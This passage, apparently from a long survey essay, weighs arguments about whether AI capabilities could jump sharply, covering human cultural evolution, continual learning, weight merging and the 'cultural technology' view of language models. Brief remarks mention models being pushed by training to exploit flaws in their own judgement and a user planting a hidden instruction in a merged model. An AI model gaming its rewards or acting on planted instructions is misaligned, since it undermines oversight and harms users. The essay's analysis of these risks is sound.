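Pope's fallback is that his essay never needed to explain why humans in particular broke through. Language, sociable brains and life on land may all have been necessary too. But as long as the jump also required a huge unused resource, in this case what brains learned and then lost, he argues that it won't happen in AI training, which has no comparable resource. This is logically valid, since removing one necessary condition is enough to block an effect. Kulveit complains that it makes the argument vaguer, and asks whether the energy stored in wood would also count as an unused resource. If almost anything counts, Pope can't be sure that AI has none, but if only lost learning counts, he again has to defend a specific theory of human origins.

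Kulveit's reply holds up, but it mostly supports agnosticism. Pope's argument depends on our understanding the human jump, and Kulveit gives good grounds for thinking that we don't. He acknowledges that this doesn't make evolution strong evidence for a sharp left turn, though he thinks that viewing culture as a search suggests, if anything, sudden change.

### How much AI training throws away

Kulveit also doubts that AI avoids wasting what it learns. If you explain something new to GPT-4 and then open a new chat, that information is gone, while a person would remember it. This looks a lot like the loss that Pope attributes to animals.

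A commenter on Pope's essay gave what is probably the best answer. He estimated that the learning animals did during their lives, and lost when they died, involved around a million times more computation than natural selection, so keeping even a small part of it made a huge difference. Language models use most of their computation in training and comparatively little during conversations. Even if developers could save everything a model works out in conversation, they would not have a learning process more powerful than training.

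The answer depends on that proportion, and the commenter added the words "at least currently". Developers have since trained models to write out long chains of thought, working through a problem step by step before answering. In a later exchange under the same essay, one reader asked whether very long chains on hard problems now meet Pope's conditions for a human-style jump, since so much problem-solving happens inside each one. Another said that training can adjust the weights according to what the chain contains, whereas evolution cannot write an animal's experiences into its genes. The same reader added that the model doesn't restart from random weights after each chain, whereas every newborn brain must start over.

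Both differences are real, but they apply to chains produced during training. What a model works out for a customer may still be lost when the session ends, unless someone saves it and uses it later. The size of the loss depends on how much of this work models do and how much of it is new, so the commenter's comparison needs repeating as those proportions change.

### Whether the human case is still evidence

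Pope would drop evolution from AI forecasts altogether, and Mowshowitz thinks this misunderstands how evidence works. He argues that if civilization had reached its present level through millions of years of slow, steady gains, people would surely feel safer about AI. If that smooth history would have been evidence against a jump in AI capabilities, the history we actually have must be evidence for one.

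Pope's reply uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, to assess the claim that learning systems in general tend to improve in leaps. According to Pope, Soares assumes that a human jump was almost certain if this tendency exists and almost impossible if it doesn't, which would make the jump very strong evidence for it. Pope thinks the jump is almost no evidence for the tendency, because it was almost certain either way. On his account, culture let people keep what earlier generations had learned, and that was enough to cause the jump.

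The rule gives the following results for someone who starts out 30% confident in the general tendency and thinks it would have guaranteed the human jump. The 30% is arbitrary.

| Chance of the human jump without a general tendency | Confidence in the tendency after seeing the jump |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 80% | 35% |
| 100% | 30% |

Mowshowitz is right in principle, since the evidence counts for nothing only in the last row, but Pope is right that it may count for very little. Pope considers Mowshowitz's slow-growing world close to impossible and says it would contradict nearly all his models of how learning systems gain abilities. Mowshowitz partly conceded the point, agreeing that if the human jump was bound to happen, people should stop citing it and discuss the mechanisms that made it inevitable.

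Animals with capable brains lived and died for hundreds of millions of years without a jump like the one human culture made possible, so the loss of learning at death did not by itself make such a jump likely in any given lineage. Pope's near-certainty is more plausible for a lineage that had already begun to accumulate culture, but that leaves open what started the accumulation. Kulveit's objection supports Mowshowitz on this point. The less sure we are of the cause, the further up the table we should be, though still a long way from the first row.

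Mowshowitz's second argument is that the two routes to a fast takeoff that Pope concedes, AI systems doing AI research and AI systems collecting new training data, are both very similar to human culture. People work out how to teach other people, and they create lessons and books for their children to learn from. Pope sees little similarity for AI research and a moderate amount for data collection. More importantly, he thinks we should work out what causes what in each process and carry over only the causes they share, rather than rely on similarity. For example, both evolution and AI development suggest that a stronger learning process run for longer achieves more. This predicts more of the progress we already see in AI, but an explosion for humans, because culture suddenly released five to nine orders of magnitude more learning power than genetic evolution had used.

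Pope's method is the better one, but it doesn't make the danger small. If AI systems could do the work of human researchers, with many copies running at machine speed, Mowshowitz expects development to become orders of magnitude faster. Even if they took over the work one role at a time, he thinks the change would take years, compared with decades for the information age and centuries for industrial civilization. He also rejects Pope's expectation that the gains would be narrow. Human abilities grew unevenly too, and people used each new ability to get past the next obstacle until their abilities were very general.

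Pope's remaining objection is partly about definitions, because he doesn't count a fast takeoff as a sharp left turn unless alignment also breaks down. This part of Mowshowitz's reply therefore still holds as a claim about capabilities. However, it depends on what automated researchers could do, and it would be just as strong without the comparison between AI and evolution.

### A threshold of understanding

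A different reply comes from a commenter under Pope's essay, who accepts most of his account of the past but still predicts a jump. The commenter agrees that culture, not better brains, made humans powerful, but points out that the scientific revolution also stands out in human history, along with the beginning of culture. Much of traditional culture, such as the preparation of bitter manioc, works without people understanding why. Science requires at least some people to understand what they are doing, and once they did, they could get much more out of what earlier generations had recorded.

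The commenter suspects that AI has a similar threshold ahead of it. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was trained on a vast amount of text but made little use of it. It could be trained on a book about biases in human thinking without starting to look for biases in its own. Past some level of understanding, a model would begin to tell good ideas from bad ones and work out what to learn next, and this improvement would apply to everything it had been trained on. On this view, a large stock of culture makes the jump sharper because the model has more material to start using. The catch-up argument assumes that a model has already gained what it can from its training text, while the commenter's view implies that most of the text's value is still unused.

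Two thought experiments support the idea. In the first, you score 95% on a school test and a classmate scores 100%. The classmate is a little more curious and chooses slightly better books, and by the end of university is far ahead of you. In the second, many copies of a 12-year-old's mind get 1,000 years to read the whole internet. The commenter doubts that they would produce anything useful. Copies of the same person at 19 might fail too, but they might do extremely well, because they could plan, divide the work and notice when an approach was failing.

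The classmates show only that small advantages add up, which can happen smoothly. The copies come closer to showing a real threshold, which the commenter places at the point where a mind can build one insight on another without the results getting worse. The change at that point could be abrupt. If a piece of research has 100 steps, each of which depends on the one before, a researcher who gets each step right 95% of the time will complete it without a mistake about 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step the figure is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. In any field where long chains of reasoning matter, a modest gain in reliability therefore turns near-certain failure into frequent success. Real researchers go back and correct mistakes, which makes the change less steep, but correcting them takes the same kind of judgement.

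Another commenter raised two objections. The first is that people of moderate intelligence can understand the scientific method and use it well without becoming superhuman, so an AI that has only just grasped it shouldn't be superhuman either. This is fair, but the reply depends on combining that understanding with very wide reading, and no person has read more than a small fraction of what a language model has. The second, stronger objection is that developers can use each generation of models to filter or write the training data for the next. If they do, models will gradually exploit the better parts of the written record, leaving less of an overhang by the time one of them understands it deeply.

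Of the four replies, this one contradicts the catch-up argument most directly and relies most on intuition. The commenter concedes that the path from the 12-year-old to the 19-year-old could be gradual. Pope expects broad gains only when the training data becomes broader, while this reply predicts that a model crossing a threshold of understanding would improve in many fields at once with hardly any new text.

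## The case that AI systems could build a new stock of knowledge

The catch-up argument assumes that human culture is the only large stock of knowledge AI can absorb. Some researchers think AI systems could build another. Deployed models debug programs and draft documents in millions of sessions, but they keep almost nothing from them. If developers found a way to save what the models learn and pass it on, the result would be a new overhang, a stock of usable knowledge that later systems could absorb quickly.

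### Experience that disappears

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) noticed the loss when he tried to draft essays with models. He gives a model an outline and asks for one passage at a time. The first few paragraphs are bad, so he rewrites them and shows the model his versions. After about four paragraphs, its suggestions become useful because it has picked up his preferences. It loses them when the session ends, and the next session starts with bad paragraphs again, whereas his human editors have kept improving.

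A forum post, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, compares language models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. A model's weights hold more than anyone could learn in several lifetimes, and a context window of 128,000 tokens has room for a 300-page book. The model can learn a new notation or writing style from a few examples in that window, but doing so does not change its weights.

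This is the loss that Kulveit raised against Pope, and it resembles the way an animal's learning dies with it. How much it matters depends on what the models were doing, and much of that is repetition. A model learns nothing worth saving from explaining photosynthesis again, but it may find something nobody has written down if it spends a day tracing a fault in an unusual machine. The argument from discarded experience depends on models doing a lot of this second kind of work, and nobody has a good count of how much they do.

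### Books by models, for models

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), Patel put Pope's argument to Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who later led Tesla's self-driving work. In Patel's version, models get cultural accumulation automatically, since they can train on the same text and on one another's outputs. Karpathy answered "yes and no". Models receive human culture, but he thinks they have no culture of their own.

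Karpathy described what a culture of large language models, or "LLM culture", might look like. In the simplest case, a model would edit a giant scratchpad as it read and worked. A model could also write a book for other models to read and take ideas from. He said that nothing equivalent existed yet, and wondered whether developers give models so much ready-made knowledge that the models have little incentive to create their own.

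Some of the parts already exist. Coding agents, models that write and run programs over many steps, load files of instructions at the start of each session. Chatbots keep summaries of earlier conversations, and developers package instructions into folders that an agent can open when it needs them. Most of this serves one user or one project. A culture in Karpathy's sense would need a growing shared library that models write for their own purposes and that later models correct and extend.

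Computers copy text perfectly, so any loss comes when a model turns its experience into text. Patel imagines a student who tries to play the saxophone once, makes a mistake and leaves notes for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. He thinks nobody will play well on a first attempt from notes alone, however long the line of students.

The loss also affects text-only work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, summarizes a long session when its context window fills up. Patel found that the agent would then often undo an optimization they had worked hard to reach, because the summary left out the reason for it. A manioc cook makes the same mistake if she shortens the recipe because she can't see what the long soaking is for. The losses compound with each summary. If a session needed a new summary every half hour and each kept 95% of the important details, only about 44% would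 remain after eight hours. An agent can avoid some of this loss by keeping the full log, but only if it searches the log for the right things.

Later models could load pages of the library into the context window, or developers could train new models on the whole collection. Patel compared the two methods using Meta's Llama 3. The 70-billion-weight version was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves room in the weights for roughly 0.07 bits per token. In the context window, the same model stores about 320 kilobytes per token, or roughly 35 million times as much. The comparison exaggerates the difference in knowledge, because the model computes those 320 kilobytes from the text and its existing weights, which adds no facts about the world. But it fits Karpathy's description of trained-in knowledge as a "hazy recollection" and the context window as working memory. Models could use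 a few pages of notes precisely, while a whole library would have to go into the weights, where it would lose detail.

The main objection is that errors accumulate. A later model may treat a false note as fact and build on it in its own notes, which makes the error look better supported. Karpathy thought that the models of 2025 lacked the judgement to prevent this. He called them "savant kids" who have perfect memories and can produce convincing rubbish, but don't really know what they are doing.

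That judgement is a year old, and models have improved since. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that newer models use saved notes more sensibly. In its author's experience, Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, kept bringing up an irrelevant note, while Claude ignored it. But judging whether a note is relevant is easier than judging whether it is true, and a shared library needs models that can do both. Experiments can test whether models correct their errors as fast as they make them.

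### Learning on the job and merging the results

Patel draws a different lesson from the saxophone. He argues that a student's experience eventually has to go into the brain, so a model's has to go into the weights. He wants continual learning, in which a model retains what it learns from experience after deployment instead of starting each task from the same fixed state. Copies that learned this way could also pool their results. In June 2025 he imagined AIs spread across the economy whose combined learning would amount to one AI learning every job in the world. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he pictured billions of human-like intelligences that can "copy and merge all their learnings".

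The researcher Beren Millidge suggested to him how the merging might work:

1. A company sends out many copies of a model to do different jobs.
2. Each copy learns as it works and becomes a specialist.
3. The copies bring what they have learned back to a central "hive mind" model, which trains on it in batches.
4. The next copies start from the improved central model.

The third step is a form of distillation, so it transfers what appears in the specialists' outputs and can miss a skill that rarely appears there. Human apprenticeship has the same limit, but an apprentice can't learn from a million masters. Suppose a useful lesson turns up once in a million jobs. Someone who does 10,000 jobs in a career has about a 1% chance of encountering it. If a million copies do one job each, the chance that at least one of them encounters it is 63%, and after a successful merger every copy would have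 it.

All of this requires a model that can change its weights on the job without damaging what it already knows. Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes an experiment with Hope, a design from researchers at Google in which different parts of the network update at different speeds. The model had to learn Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with few written sources, one after the other. An ordinary model lost much of the first language when it learned the second, but a version with three levels of updating did nearly as well as if it had learned only one. This evidence is encouraging but small in scale. The largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights, and the researchers also adapted an existing model with 8 billion, both far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

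Cost is another obstacle. Providers now run thousands of users' requests through one set of weights at once. Patel estimated in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) that one efficient model needs to handle more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to make full use of the hardware. Serving one person from a private, constantly changing set of weights might use computing power 100 times less efficiently. Large companies could generate enough simultaneous requests themselves, so they would probably get personalised models first.

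Opinions differ on how soon this will arrive. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agrees with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck, while Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei is more optimistic.

A harder problem is that models learn little from experience unless they can tell success from failure. A model learns what was wrong with a paragraph when Patel rewrites it, but when a customer reads an answer and closes the window, it can't tell whether the answer solved the problem or the customer gave up. Without clear feedback, a million copies can all learn the same plausible mistake. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Patel's June essay, thinks people learn at work largely by noticing for themselves that something went well or badly. He says current AI systems are worse at this, particularly when training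 pushes them to exploit any flaw in their own judgement, and that they also learn less from each example. He regards both as differences of degree that are already shrinking, so the problem may become less serious.

A machine has already added to a stock of knowledge that others built on, but it did so in the board game Go, where the rules decide who won and success is therefore easy to recognise. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) report in *Machine culture* that professional players' decisions hardly improved from 1950 until 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the champion Lee Sedol, and then improved suddenly. Players copied some of the program's moves and also developed moves unlike those of AlphaGo or earlier human players.

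### Sharing weights directly

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, thinks digital minds have a much better way to share knowledge than language. He first imagines a computer that, like a brain, exploits the quirks of its own physical parts. Hinton (2023) explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that such a machine's knowledge would be useless on any other hardware and would be lost when the machine stopped working. A younger machine could learn only by imitating the older one's outputs, which he calls "a slow and painful process". But digital computers can all run the same network, so anything one copy learns can be transferred directly to the others.

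In a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton estimated that a sentence carries perhaps 100 bits of information and that people exchange around 10 bits a second, while copies of a network can share trillions. *Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?* gives a higher figure for people, 39 to 60 bits a second, but this barely changes the gap. Hinton's own summary of the gap varies more. He said "billions of times better" in the interview, but the abstract of the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, which he gave the same month, gives "millions of times more efficient".

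Even the lower figure may mislead, because the number of bits exchanged doesn't measure how much knowledge is passed on. Two copies of a model may exchange a trillion numbers to share what one of them learned from a short article. A few words can change how a person acts for the rest of their life, if that person already knows enough to use them.

The method itself is simple. Suppose *N* copies start with the same weights *w* and each studies different data. Copy *i* calculates a gradient *g*ᵢ, which gives the direction and rate at which its error rises as the weights change. All the copies then move to

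*w* − *η* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ)/*N*,

where *η* sets the size of the step. If each copy has studied the same amount of data, this is exactly the step that one model would take after studying all of it. Nothing is lost by dividing up the reading.

Developers already train large models this way, and Hinton gives it as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. Models have therefore already received part of the gain from weight sharing, which helped them absorb human culture. Weight sharing can add to a new overhang only if developers extend it to what copies learn after deployment.

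That extension is difficult because averaging is exact only when the copies stay synchronized. After weeks in different jobs, two copies may have stored similar skills in different parts of their networks, and averaging them can then degrade both skills. Copies that start from the same weights may stay similar enough to merge, but merging becomes less reliable as they diverge. Patel acknowledges that combining many separately updated models is harder than updating one. He expects developers to solve the problem "in due time" but doesn't say how.

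Weight sharing also makes copies think alike. Brinkmann and colleagues describe culture as evolving through variation, transmission and selection. Hinton's method transmits knowledge very well but reduces variation, because each round of averaging makes the copies identical again. If they share a blind spot, their agreement doesn't show that they are right. Patel counts fewer than five prominent AI minds today, and says they are rather similar because they trained on roughly the same data. He expects continual learning to make them more varied, since different models will have different experiences. This is plausible for rival companies' models, but much less so for copies that one company merges every night. Patel also worries that a user could sabotage a merged model by planting a hidden instruction that reaches everyone else. A company could keep several lines of models apart and share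 only what it had tested, but it would lose some of the speed that makes the method attractive.

### Why one advance could have a sudden effect

Supporters expect a large gain because models already have most of what they need. They have enormous knowledge, learn quickly within a session, are easy to copy and do a huge amount of work every day, but they lack a reliable way to turn that work into lasting knowledge. A good method of continual learning could let them learn from the saved records of past sessions as well as from new ones, much as Champollion's decipherment opened up a backlog of existing texts. Patel predicted "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models", and thought that an AI able to learn on the job might quickly become superintelligent without further improvements to its algorithms.

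Greenblatt roughly estimates how large the gain could be. He calculates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 3 × 10²³ operations, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon. An AI that learned as much as a person does from the same computation could get more than 3,000 lifetimes of learning from one such run, and he thinks it would be vastly superhuman almost immediately. However, he expects developers to automate AI research before they can match the best human learners, and he warns that capabilities might not rise so fast if efficient learning takes far more computation.

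The backlog is also smaller than the number of past sessions suggests, because developers can't recover unsaved conversations and many companies won't let a supplier train on their work. Patel expects AI companies to offer discounts to customers who agree, and perhaps to withhold their best models from those who refuse.

Patel himself expects the change to be gradual. He thinks some company will release a poor early version of continual learning, rivals will copy it, and reaching a human level may then take another five to ten years. He also expects diminishing returns, since the millionth AI consultant is unlikely to notice much that the others have missed. Someone who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied to his June essay that companies might retrain a model on its recent work every week at first, and later every day. Hieroglyphic texts became readable quickly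 because Champollion's method worked well from the start. If the first version of continual learning recovers 1% of what a session could teach, and each later version recovers a little more, even a very large backlog would take years to use.

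## The case that language models pass culture on but do not add to it

AI systems can build a new overhang only if they find things out as they work. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue that today's models don't do this. They group large models with writing, print and libraries, which give people access to what others have learned.

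### Models as a cultural technology

Any technology is cultural in the loose sense that people teach it to one another. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs*, Shalizi (2025) reserves the term "cultural technology" for one that changes how knowledge passes between people, as writing and sound recording did. He compares language models to old library card catalogues, and thinks worrying about an uncontrollable AI is about as sensible as having nightmares about the catalogues going feral.

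A model is more flexible than a catalogue, and Farrell and colleagues also compare it to a market. A market price condenses a lot of information into one number, which buyers can use without knowing how the goods were made. Similarly, a model condenses an enormous body of writing, loses much of the detail and lets people recombine what is left. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

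According to the article, language models lack the ability to investigate. People and other animals perceive a changing world, act on it, build theories about it and revise them as evidence comes in, while language models only predict text. Farrell and colleagues think this is why models keep making things up, and they don't expect more data or computing power to change it. In the later essay *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, Farrell (2025) emphasizes feedback. A child learns from trying something and failing, but a model has no such direct link between contact with physical reality and changes to what it has learned.

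The article doesn't discuss the sharp left turn, but its argument has a clear implication for it. Cultural progress needs some people to make discoveries and others to copy them. If models only copy, they can give everyone access to the whole human record, but the record will grow only as fast as people add to it, and making the models larger won't produce a jump beyond it.

Even if language models only pass culture on, their effects could be large. Farrell and colleagues compare them to print, which helped bring about the Enlightenment and the French Revolution, and point out that formal science depended on new cultural technologies such as journals and rapid mail. In the retention model, anything that helps people keep more of what they know, or get more new ideas out of it, can move a population past the threshold for lasting growth. A good enough cultural technology could therefore set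 off another jump in human knowledge, with people still making the discoveries.

Farrell and colleagues also concede that there is no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day seek the truth as people do, since brains manage it, although in 2025 they considered all such systems far from human ability. They suggest, too, that models could reveal patterns across human knowledge that no individual can see. Such a pattern would be new knowledge once somebody confirmed it, so their position has to allow that models can produce something new. It is more defensible as the claim that a person has to work out which of a model's outputs are worth keeping. Byrnes said much the same of models without discernment, but he expects future AI to acquire it.

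### Mechanized tradition

Shalizi (2026), in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, a talk he gave in March 2026, condensed his own version of the argument into five steps:

1. Generative AI retrieves and combines information. Researchers can estimate how much each training document influenced a particular answer, although models also produce text that they could not have memorized.
2. It can do this because it has learned formulas, such as templates, genres and stock phrases.
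3. Much of human culture is formulaic too, including oral epics, scientific papers and the plots of stories.
4. Formulas are traditions, and following one saves people from having to think everything through again.
5. Generative AI is therefore mechanized tradition.

Shalizi takes his central distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun. Intelligence belongs to one person and dies with that person unless they give it some lasting form. Intellect is what a community has stored up from many acts of intelligence. In Barzun's example, millions of people who could never have invented the alphabet have learned it, while Charlemagne, though intelligent, never learned it. This resembles the distinction between within-lifetime learning and the cultural stock. Shalizi thinks models give people access to intellect but have no intelligence. That access is partial because it covers only traditions that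 people have put online, and perhaps only their outward forms.

The third step creates a problem for the conclusion. If human work is largely formulaic, then a system that works by formula might still make discoveries, as scientists do when they apply a standard method to a new case. To rule this out, Shalizi would have to show that discovery needs something else that models can't acquire, and the five steps don't show this. The economist Brad DeLong likes the talk, but his comments on it make the problem harder to avoid. In *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, his annotated repost of the slides, DeLong (2026) suggests that much supposedly original human thought is also mechanical repetition. He adds that the hardest part of a problem is often choosing which earlier thinker to follow, and that models may have an advantage there because they can try so many.

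### Human data and the "bitter lesson"

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research. Researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of chess, Go or speech into their programs, and general methods that made better use of computing power had outperformed those programs. Many people regard language models as the latest example of such a method.

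Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, argues that language models may go against Sutton's bitter lesson. Sutton warned against knowledge that researchers write into a system by hand, but human knowledge can also enter through training data, and language models need vast amounts of it. A chess program can generate as many games as it needs, select which positions to study and get equally reliable results from all of them. Text has to be written by people, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Rogers concludes that scaling has increased AI's dependence on human knowledge.

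She doesn't think text written by models solves the problem. In her terms, it can improve form but not content. A model can produce thousands of summaries to teach another model what a summary looks like, but it can't make up the facts that go into them. She also points out that a few patterns in language are very common and a huge number are rare. Almost any large sample covers the common ones, but developers may not know which rare ones their model has missed.

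Rogers makes a good case about where the abilities of pretrained models come from, but how far it limits future models depends on the subject. She calls the dependence unavoidable where human knowledge is a large part of what a model has to represent, unlike in physics and abstract logic. Computing power alone will not give a model a Kalahari hunter's knowledge of arrow poison, but a model could find a proof that no human has written, and a proof assistant could confirm it. Sutton has asked whether systems that learn from experience rather than from people will eventually replace language models, which suggests that he sees dependence on human data as a weakness of the current method, not a permanent limit on AI.

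### Children, adults and models in a test of tool use

The main experimental support for the cultural view is two kinds of test that Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) describe in *Imitation versus Innovation*. They reasoned that if a model trained on text can do something, people could in principle learn to do it from culture alone, and that an ability models lack may require contact with the world.

In the tool test, people had to choose an object to replace the usual tool for a task. To draw a circle without a compass, for example, they could choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The ruler is the object most people associate with a compass, but only the teapot has a round edge to trace. In a separate "imitation" task, they chose which of the same objects went best with the compass. The researchers tested 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults, and put the same questions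 to several language models. The table's scores for OpenAI's models come from a later account, *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025).

| Group | Matched the associated object (imitation) | Chose the workable substitute (innovation) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 58.9% |

GPT-4 was about as good as people at matching objects but worse than young children at finding substitutes. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for innovation with tools. Gjerde and colleagues read the scores differently, because the children were further behind the adults than GPT-4 was behind the children, and nobody concluded that children can't innovate. Random guesses would be right a third of the time, and even GPT-3.5 did better than that, so it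 had learned something relevant.

Gjerde and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems, so that no model could have seen them in training, and made them harder by adding a second tempting wrong answer. In one problem, the choices for taking a hot cake out of an oven were a beach towel, a saucepan lid, a chef's hat and a balloon. In the first experiment, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 85% when the researchers told it to assess each object before choosing. The 100 adults averaged less than one percentage point higher. When GPT-4o had to answer without reasoning first, it scored about 12 points lower than the adults.

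A second experiment, with 296 people, gave a similar result for the standard problems. With nine objects to choose from instead of four, people scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 71%, though this time the researchers didn't ask it to assess each object. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Anthropic, dropped from 75% to 47% when it saw pictures instead of words. Models had improved quickly on some problems. When asked to sweep a floor without a broom, GPT-3.5 never chose the wig, while GPT-4o always did and compared the hair to bristles. Neither model recognized that a ruler can cut a cucumber, though 80% of people did.

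The original test therefore shows only what models could do in 2023. The repeat is also dated because it used models from 2024, which scored best when simply told to think step by step. Developers have since made step-by-step thinking a central part of training.

Under the original reasoning, a failure on these tests suggests that an ability needs contact with the world, but a success suggests only that people can learn the ability from culture after all. By that standard, GPT-4o's good scores don't count against the cultural view, because its defenders can reclassify finding substitutes as imitation. But that also makes the low scores of 2023 weak evidence for the view. Choosing a teapot from a list is also very different from discovering something that no human knows.

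The other test was closer to science. Yiu and colleagues describe a virtual machine, called a blicket detector, that lights up when certain blocks are on it. Some versions need only one right block, and others need a combination. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying blocks themselves. The researchers gave language models written descriptions of what the children had done and seen, but the models of the time struggled to work out the rule. Because the models could not choose their own experiments, the test compared how well children and models draw conclusions but did not measure how well models explore.

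### How this differs from the catch-up argument

The cultural view is easy to confuse with the catch-up argument because in both, most of what models can do comes from human culture. The difference is that models can also make discoveries according to the catch-up argument, though more slowly than they can copy, whereas on the cultural view people still have to make the discoveries.

If people stopped adding to the written record while AI systems kept running and training, knowledge would keep growing, perhaps slowly, according to the catch-up argument. If the cultural view is right, the models would rearrange existing knowledge without adding to it in any lasting way. Continual learning wouldn't help much in that case, because the models would make few discoveries to retain.

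The cultural view is therefore easier to refute. If AI systems steadily made discoveries, choosing and confirming them without human judgement, that would count heavily against the view even if each discovery took years. The catch-up argument, by contrast, allows for such slow progress. AlphaGo is already a problem for anyone who extends the cultural view to all AI, since Go players learned from moves that no human had taught it.

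Farrell and Shalizi apply the argument more narrowly. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they concentrate on language models and leave aside scientific uses of AI, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. They still call it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making. The narrower scope makes their position more plausible but less useful for forecasting, because a jump in capabilities might come from the systems they set aside.

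### Training on checked attempts

The best reply to the cultural view is that developers no longer train language models only to predict human writing. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from a checker, such as a set of software tests or a proof assistant.

An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from pretraining. Suppose that people who attempt a certain kind of problem solve it once in 1,000 tries. A model that imitated them perfectly would succeed equally rarely, because pretraining rewards it for matching what people write, mistakes included. If the model then makes 100,000 attempts, about 100 will pass the checker, and training on those makes similar attempts more likely. After several rounds, the model may succeed most of the time, although no one in the training data succeeded that often. The improvement comes from attempts that the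 model wrote and the checker selected, not from people passing on what they already knew.

This kind of training also supplies some of the feedback that Farrell thinks models lack. A model can learn from a failed test that its program is wrong, whatever people have written about similar programs. The test comes from a formal system and not from the physical world, but in mathematics and software a formal system is often the right source of feedback. When Farrell and colleagues discuss reinforcement learning, they mean training on ratings by human workers. Their account fits those ratings well, because the workers pass their own judgement on to the model, but it does not fit the results of a proof assistant.

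Shalizi himself writes, in a footnote to his card-catalogue essay, that developers could deliberately train a model away from the patterns in its original text, and he considers the possibilities huge. His example is a hobbyist who trains an image generator almost entirely on its own earlier pictures of a fantasy world. The hobbyist's work is nearly the only AI image-making he has found artistically interesting.

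Defenders of the cultural view can answer that people still write the problems, build the checkers and provide the text the model first learns from. This is true, but a young mathematician also takes problems, notation and standards of proof from other people, and we still credit her with her theorems. Defenders can also say that a system trained this way has become one of the truth-seeking systems that Farrell and colleagues thought possible in principle. Their description of ordinary language models would then still hold, but it would no longer give any reason to expect AI to stop at the human record, because developers can start with an ordinary model and add the new training.

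The reply doesn't apply to the many fields that have no checker. Even in fields that have one, a rising success rate doesn't prove that a model has discovered anything, because training may only have made it more consistent in using methods it had already learned from text.

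## The human jump: what experiments with children, apes and other animals show

Pope, Byrnes and Kulveit each make assumptions about what set humans apart, and experiments with children and other living animals can partly test them. If humans got ahead only because they passed on more of what they learned, young children and apes should do about equally well on problems they face alone, and children should lead mainly in learning from others. If humans have a new kind of mind, children should also do better when they have nobody to copy.

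### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

In 2007, Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. Some tasks involved physical objects and others dealing with other individuals. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, the chimpanzees, who were ten years old on average, performed very similarly to the children on the physical tasks, but the children outperformed both species of ape on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues argued that this did not support the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence.

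The result is close to what Pope's argument requires. A toddler who understands objects no better than a chimpanzee, but learns much more from other people, will be far ahead of the chimpanzee within a few years.

The children's age matters, though. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) cites the view that an ape can do anything a child can until the child is about three. If children start to outperform apes after that, Herrmann and colleagues may have tested them just before a general advantage appeared. The children had also spent two and a half years among people who talked to them, which may explain part of their lead on social tasks.

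Tests with older children have mixed results. According to Laland and Seed's *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* (2021), children who have to make a tool by themselves don't seem to outdo the best animal tool users until they are eight or nine. One such task is to bend a wire into a hook, which a crow has managed. Preschool children do better when they have to get food out of a tube without dropping it into a trap. Apes, capuchin monkeys and crows can learn the basic version too, but when experimenters move the trap so that it may support the food instead of catching it, preschoolers usually adjust, while most chimpanzees and members of the crow family fail. These results suggest that children are not unusually inventive when they work alone, but that they understand causes better than apes do, even before they start school.

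### A puzzle box with three stages

Dean and colleagues (2012) tested accumulation more directly by giving children, chimpanzees and capuchins a puzzle box with three stages of rising difficulty. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that some chimpanzees and capuchins learned one-stage and two-stage solutions from others, but only the children, aged three or four, learned the three-stage solution. Laland, who was one of the experimenters, adds in a review with Seed that success was strongly correlated with imitation, teaching and spoken instruction, both between and within species.

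That correlation favours the view that humans got ahead by transmitting more. Cantlon and Piantadosi think instead that the third stage of the experiment had too much information for the apes and monkeys to take in, because the animals did learn from others and failed only when the sequence became longer. The correlation within species doesn't exclude this, since a child with a better memory might find it easier both to imitate and to solve the box.

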